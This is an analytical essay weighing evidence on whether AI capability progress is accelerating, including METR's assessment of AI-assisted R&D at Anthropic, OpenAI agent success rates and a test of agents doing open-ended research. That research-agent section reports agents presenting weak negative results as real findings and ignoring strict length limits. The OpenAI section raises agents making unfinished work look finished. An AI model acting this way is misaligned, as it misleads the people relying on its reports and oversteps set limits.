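Four models are too few to tell whether the pace is still accelerating or rose once and then held steady. The pace rises at every step, but if o1's score were two points lower, the three rates would be about 8, 15 and 16, which looks like a single rise followed by a steady pace.

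The break in April 2024 needs checking too, since Ho and colleagues' method often found an acceleration in simulations where there was none.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran a stricter test in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each one predicted results that weren't used in the fitting. That check matters because a curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit past results better, even if it doesn't predict future ones any better.

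In the formulas, t is the time in years since the first result, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | stays the same |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | changes once, possibly with a jump |
| Broken line | a straight line with at most one break | changes once, if at all |
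| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite on a fixed date |

For ECI, Epoch first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added one model at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it reached the end of the data. It judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the following six months.

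It did the same with three other measures: the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; an index of mathematical ability built from FrontierMath, the hardest problems in MATH and several contests; and an index based on WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch also prepared each dataset in four ways. The simplest used only models that set a new record. Another drew a straight line between consecutive records and used a value for every day, so that companies couldn't make progress look faster just by releasing models more often. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

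Fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so that index showed no acceleration.

This is good evidence that something changed around the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about what changed and about the shape of progress since. Several of the curves with a rising pace predicted nearly as well as the split on at least one measure. Epoch tested the winner by leaving out one result, or one block of results, at a time. It counted any curve that then beat the winner in at least 5% of cases as a serious rival, and concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

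The reasoning split was also made with hindsight. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and no curve fitted to earlier data could have predicted the jump. The split is justified only if it predicted what happened afterwards.

The split also does not prove that reasoning itself caused the speed-up. Over the same few months, developers began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models do far more computation per question. The extra computation raises scores even when the model is no better, so it may account for part of the gain.

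WeirdML may be an exception because it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools, which is not the kind of work developers have recently trained models for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change of pace. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less in abilities harder to check automatically.

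### One step up or continuing acceleration

A one-time increase in the pace of progress and a continuing acceleration can look the same for a year or two and then produce very different gains. The table shows the total gain under three assumptions after a hypothetical rise in pace to 15 points a year.

| Years from now | Pace stays at 15 | Pace rises by 4 points every year | Pace doubles every year |
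|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 34 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 57 | 105 |
| 4 | 60 | 84 | 225 |

After two years, the first two columns differ by only four points, a gap small enough that an unusually good or bad model could hide it. After four years they differ by 24 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The cause of a speed-up matters more than how well a curve fits. If a new training method raises the pace once, progress follows the first column unless someone finds another such method. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, each gain can raise the pace again, as in the other two columns. Epoch found that ECI has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 16 for the most recent stretch. This is closest to the first column.

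### An S-curve past its midpoint

A third possibility is that progress is about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued this in February in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using METR's data. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had said that any such midpoint was far in the future.

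Ge and colleagues' curve fits the measured horizons much more closely than METR's exponential does, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 20 minutes matters far more than mistaking GPT-2's two seconds for twenty when errors are measured in minutes, but far less on a logarithmic scale.

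Later models have gone well beyond the simple S-curve. This kind of curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. The best horizons were a little over two hours at the midpoint in June 2025, so the ceiling would be four or five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, was already around that level in November 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, though the lower end of its range was 5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

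Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second version, which separates a model's basic ability from its reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The two γs set how much each part contributes. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability was already slowing when reasoning took over, and the two curves combined looked like one long exponential. If it is right, progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

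They support this with a proof about several technologies that multiply each other's effects. Suppose three technologies each follow an S-curve, and their midpoints come one after another. Early on, all three grow exponentially, so their product grows three times as fast as one of them alone. As each passes its midpoint, its contribution fades, and the product's growth rate falls to about twice that of a single technology, then to the same rate, then to zero. On a logarithmic chart, the line can only bend downward. METR's line bent upward after 2024, so this simplified model can't explain the recent speed-up. The version with the reasoning term can explain it, because reasoning adds a new source of growth partway through.

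That version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026, and METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian reproduce it, ends with Claude Mythos in May. The models of early 2026 beat both forecasts. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's three-hour time horizon would have grown to less than seven hours by April 2026, when Mythos was already at 16 or more.

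ECI shows no slowdown after June 2026 either. Astra came out three months after the supposed midpoint for reasoning, on a slightly faster trend than before. Three months is too short for an S-curve to flatten much, so a plateau could still come, and anyone can fit a new S-curve with a later midpoint. Ge and colleagues offered their S-curve as a plausible alternative, not as proof that progress was ending, and so far the data have diverged from it.

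### Inside Anthropic

METR had an unusual chance to look for acceleration within one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

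METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, as its main public evidence. On this measure, the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR staff on the project also judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval, as it should be, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope fitted to the benchmark scores, and the judgment also has to allow for the benchmarks being a poor guide to progress.

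METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, but that growth had also driven progress in the earlier period. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it warned that this figure was very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace.

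Researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that it made few contributions entirely on its own. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast points out that the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI having contributed. But METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence of how much AI contributed. The parts that Anthropic removed from the published version include METR's stronger reasons for the 80% figure.

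### Why public models show less

The case for acceleration is weaker without the unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. Thezvi concedes that anyone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year until October, and its new model the following April is 15 points better than October's. Either the pace has doubled to 30 points a year, or the company has kept its old pace, which accounts for 7.5 points, and had a one-off jump of 7.5. By the next October, the total gain since the first October would be 30 points if the pace had doubled and 22.5 if there had been a one-off jump, so we need models released after April to tell which happened.

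The unreleased models were useful mainly because they were recent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it published the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

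The philosopher Toby Ord still favors a one-off jump as the explanation. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. According to Rodriguez, Ord thinks the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that gain. This is compatible with METR's finding about computing power. A company's computing power can grow at the same average rate as before but in uneven steps, and a large step halfway through a short series of scores makes the whole series look steeper.

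dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. Allowing for both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope gave 1.63 times the earlier pace, or 1.69 if the new slope began ten weeks later.

| Estimate | What it is based on | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
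| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR | includes the newest internal models, no jump | 1.9 |
| Ord | allows for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| dprkay | allows for a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 to 1.69 |

None of these estimates is 1, so the dispute is mostly about the size of the acceleration. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and other selections of benchmarks and models, and almost every version gave an estimate near 2. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence it couldn't publish, not on the test scores. That may well be true, but outsiders would have to trust evidence they can't see.

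By dprkay's best guess, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. That would mean progress is still accelerating, but this conclusion depends on a handful of models at the end of the series.

### Two companies, two breaks

Nobody has shown that the whole industry sped up again in late 2025. A comment from November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI then led the field for a while. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but doubled in late 2025, and its models caught up.

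In the public ECI figures, the frontier's pace has stayed close to 15 points a year. It would now be about four times as fast as before 2024 if both changes had affected the whole frontier. nostalgebraist suggests that each company had one speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic's came later, which fits the ECI figures well. METR also acknowledges a related weakness in its analysis, that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

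Anthropic had already released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the later break came from a large increase in reasoning training. METR also had access to data on reinforcement learning and still attributed the current pace mostly to AI's help. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't judge whether METR had good reason to rule out a late arrival of reasoning.

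If Anthropic only caught up with a method that others already had, its pace should settle down and other companies should show no second break. If AI's help with research is the cause, other companies with similar tools should speed up too, and the frontier as a whole should start to gain more than 15 ECI points a year. On METR's chart, Anthropic's recent trend is 29 AECI points a year. The AECI and ECI units may not be quite the same, but a leading company can't keep up a pace near that for long without raising the frontier's trend.

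### What could make the estimate wrong

The size of any speed-up depends on which earlier pace is used as the baseline. If Anthropic gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 a year afterwards, its progress became 1.9 times as fast. But if 15 was below the company's normal pace, and that normal pace was 20, the recent pace is only 1.45 times normal.

The index also covers tasks that a computer can easily mark, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work, where Naam thinks progress has been much slower than benchmarks imply. But METR notes that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where improvement in test scores has not sped up much even though AI has recently helped to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

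Hiring is another possible cause. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

The redactions are the largest obstacle to checking any of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His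 argument is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from reproducing the result, which covers only one company.

### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when overall AI progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. If Anthropic crosses it, the policy commits the company to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

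Anthropic's statements moved toward that threshold during 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from AI-assisted research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's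 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible as a central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a later filing, according to Rodriguez, the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The filing isn't independent confirmation of METR's result, since both rest on Anthropic's data. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, because rapid progress appeals to investors but crossing the threshold brings obligations.

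Anthropic has since published another measure of progress, its trend in pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures a model's prediction error before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released its own trend the month before. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, which shows progress but not necessarily acceleration.

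These curves could still help locate the cause of a speed-up. If benchmark scores start to rise faster while loss keeps to its earlier trend, the improvement probably comes from the later stage of training, which loss doesn't measure. If loss also starts to fall faster, and compute isn't growing faster, the cause is more likely to be better methods in the first stage.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

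Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI's help has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra's argument starts from the two things that improve AI models, more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 units of progress a year. If the total doubles from 1 to 2 while computing power still contributes 0.5, better methods have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods originally contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

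Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of discovery = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its past trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work from researchers, and doubling it takes four times as much. She then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. This brings her to roughly 10, meaning each researcher would do ten days' work each day, including thinking, reading and meetings. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since people working in parallel get in each other's way.

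The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps of the argument, assuming that computing power and better methods contribute equally at first and that AI causes the whole speed-up.

| Overall pace | Pace of better methods | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times (Ord) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
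| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 could therefore mean anything from AI being a useful assistant to AI completely changing how research works. The speed-up needed also depends on the square root, and would be smaller if researchers' work counted for more than computing power.

Direct evidence on researchers' productivity is mixed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That is close to Cotra's figure of 10, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

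Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every economic model he used. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that colleagues disagreed.

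When Anthropic suggested in April that Mythos had made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that this was equivalent to everyone working four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but said after METR's assessment that he had been seriously wrong.

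## Do faster gains on tests mean faster gains in real work?

Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from tasks that a computer can mark. Such tasks suit test designers because automatic marking is cheap and consistent across models, but few jobs consist only of them. If models improve faster on these tasks than on the rest of a job, test scores will overstate the pace of progress at work.

### Why tests and jobs can part

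A test question comes ready-made, but at work, as Lee points out, one task often connects to others.

When a job has many steps, progress at work can look either faster or slower than progress on tests. Suppose a job has 20 steps that all have to go right, and failures are independent. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score by only three points. But if the model always fails at one step, such as noticing that a client has changed her mind, it can improve at the other 19 for years and still finish no jobs.

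Training can also widen the gap between test scores and real work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) quotes Beren Millidge's point that benchmark gains partly reflect billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts, who write questions and example answers aimed at the abilities being tested. Companies also build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Practising Excel does make a model more useful to an accountant, but people can pick up unfamiliar software on the job, and Dwarkesh takes this practice as a sign that models can't. He mentions a reasonable counterargument, that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having the model learn it again for every customer.

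### OpenAI's record of its own work

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains are about as fast as those on tests. For the shorter tasks, the odds of success grew about sixfold a year, compared with 5.8-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because equal gains in ability can raise the odds by different amounts on different sets of tasks.

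In OpenAI's first such estimates, described in the September report, an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and a task's length was an estimate of how long it would take a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so even these figures favor work that is easy to check. The November update used a revised method, according to Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author who has analysed both reports, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.

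The classifier could also overstate the pace of progress if newer agents have become better at making unfinished work look finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

The success rate also depends on whether successes with human help count. In the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on these tasks by more than half.

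Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
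| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Task length may explain some of these differences, if monitoring tasks are typically shorter than programming tasks. Still, it is surprising that a kind of programming is at the bottom, since AI companies have trained their models heavily on programming.

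The differences also make the overall trend harder to read. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the agents would succeed at 52% of them, at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that part of its measured gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. The September report found notable growth between January and August in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table.

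But the mix of tasks can also shift toward harder ones. OpenAI found that researchers gave agents higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

### Naam's case against the graphs

In September, the futurist Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Two months later, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared the length of tasks AI can do inside two companies with the length that test scores imply.

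| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Test-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | 33 times as long, or about 9 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 times as long, or about 6 hours |

The real-task figures come from the companies' own reports, though Naam raised OpenAI's to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He extrapolated the test-based estimates for newer models from the models METR had tested, among which a five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) went with about one doubling of the 80% horizon. He also argues that the gap between the two sets of figures is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than it would have risen on test-based trends.

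His figures are good evidence that a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks doesn't mean several hours of dependable work in an office. The claim about slow growth is weaker, because it depends heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check. If each band of tasks counts as one length (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the geometric midpoints), a curve like METR's gives these horizons:

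| Standard | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At the 50% standard, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled almost as quickly as METR's test-based horizons, which have doubled about every four months since 2023, but at the 80% standard it barely changed. On these figures, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's original tests, by contrast, the two horizons grew at almost the same rate. The 80% horizon matters more to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it.

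The second row is also very sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have nearly tripled by October, and if it had been 11%, the horizon would have shrunk. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data and this calculation uses unadjusted data.

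The 80% standard also needs care at work because ambiguous requests and broken tools affect it more than the 50% standard. Suppose they cause 15% of requests to fail. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. At the slope implied by the October figures, this divides the 80% horizon by about eight but the 50% horizon by only 1.7. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says its size makes little difference to his overall conclusions.

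Part of the gap may also come from METR and OpenAI assuming people with different expertise. METR's task lengths are for skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about 3.3-fold. At one doubling about every four months, the remaining gap equals about seven months of progress. OpenAI's September report says only that it estimated the time "a human" would take, so the size of this correction is unknown.

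The period from June to October is also short. A horizon that doubled every four months would have doubled only once in that time, and a change in what people delegated could have hidden much of that growth. Google's data, which Naam took from the release of its Gemini Argon model, cover a single period and can't show growth. So Naam has a strong case about the level AI has reached at work but a much weaker one about how fast that level is rising.

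### A research question instead of an exam

"PhD-level" suggests an ability to do research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that ability more directly than any question-and-answer benchmark in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

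This design solves several problems with ordinary tests. The agent couldn't look up the findings because they were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their research directions closely resembled those of the original authors. But both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

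The logs show that both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget and ignored strict limits on the length of the paper.

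Kirgis and colleagues didn't give the same task to human researchers, so the study has no human baseline. Most people might also fail if they had six days for a question that took the authors months. But the time limit can't fully explain the agents' failure, because they finished with hours to spare even though their papers fell short of their own standards.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Peer review is also unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, but these two papers were far from the borderline. The team also repeated the experiment on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

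Other projects have had AI-written papers accepted. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi, prepared with some human help, was accepted at a major language conference. Kirgis and colleagues object that developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, for example, ten submissions would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

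The study used only two papers, too few to give a reliable success rate, and stronger models have come out since. It also measured performance at only one point in time, so it can't yet show how quickly models are improving. The team plans to repeat the exercise with new unpublished papers and newer models, which could measure that. For now, the study is good evidence that a model from the period when GPQA scores were already above 90% could do the engineering that research involves but still lack the judgment a doctorate is supposed to certify.

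### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how AI affects people's ordinary work. They followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. This makes it less likely that they mistook a general rise in activity for an effect of the tools.

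The figures below are for developers who used three generations of tools together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
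| Releases | 1.3 |

AI made developers 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on the measure. Lines of code are the worst measure because a longer program isn't necessarily more useful. The number of releases is closer to what a customer would notice.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by *weak links*. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to ship, and more code doesn't give that person more time. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If both start at 1 and count equally, the standard formula with that value is:

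output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are only for illustration. If AI's part doubles and the human part stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI's part grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more. A second doubling in AI's ability could therefore affect releases much less than the first, however quickly it came.

So the pace of releases is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, although it is a good measure of how fast the software industry is moving. If AI became reliable enough to take over some of the reviewing, review would hold up releases less, and gains in output could speed up without any change in the pace of AI progress.

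The same study found that developers had put many more new apps on several online stores since mid-2025, but that people didn't use new apps more in the first three months after launch. The extra apps may not be very good, or people may need time to find them. The study's data aren't enough to tell which, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use.

### Is work improving too?

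Slow adoption could explain weak sales or unchanged company profits even if AI is still improving. People need time to discover a tool, change how they work and decide what to trust it with. If every improvement took a year to reach ordinary work, progress there would be a year behind but just as fast. Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the OpenAI figures and doesn't explain the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, because in both cases the agents had already been given the work.

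There are also signs that AI's contribution to real work has grown. In the GitHub study, autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. At OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, according to Infobae. People who build a product may be biased in its favor, but 101 research staff also said how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of how much the staff like the agents than of how much the agents speed up research.

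METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, and that AI's help was likely the main cause. That would be stronger evidence that real research has sped up, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace.

OpenAI's researchers also described where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they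 named. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern the kind of judgment that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked.

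## Can shrinking intervals be used to predict the next milestone?

METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. By that estimate, the same amount of progress took 24 months and then 12. If the halving continued, which is not certain, it would next take six months and then three.

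| Step | Time it takes | Total time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | October 2025 |
| 2 | 12 months | 36 months | October 2026 |
| 3 | 6 months | 42 months | April 2027 |
| 4 | 3 months | 45 months | July 2027 |
| 5 | 6 weeks | 46.5 months | late August 2027 |
| 10 | about a day and a half | just under 48 months | October 2027 |

Each step uses up half the time left before the 48-month mark, so the total gets ever closer to 48 months without reaching it. If the first interval is a, and each later interval is r times the one before, with r below 1, then:

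total time = a ÷ (1 − r)

Here that is 24 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 48 months. If the pattern continued, Anthropic would have completed infinitely many steps by October 2027, each as large as all its progress from 2023 to 2025. The pattern therefore has to break before then. One possible cause is that a company usually has to train a new model to benefit from a better method, which takes time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, added this delay to its model in 2026, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

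The end date also depends heavily on the ratio. The table shows when the series would end if the pace rose at every step by METR's estimate of 1.9 times, or by either end of its confidence interval:

| Speed-up at each step | Second step takes | Total time | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 72 months | October 2029 |
| 1.9 times | 13 months | 51 months | January 2028 |
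| 2.8 times | 9 months | 37 months | November 2026 |

The last of these dates has already passed. If the pace rose once and now stays at its new level, every later step takes another year, so the series never ends.

### Milestones that crowd together

Unlike the steps to school level and PhD level, the steps in Anthropic's series are at least known to be the same size on one index.

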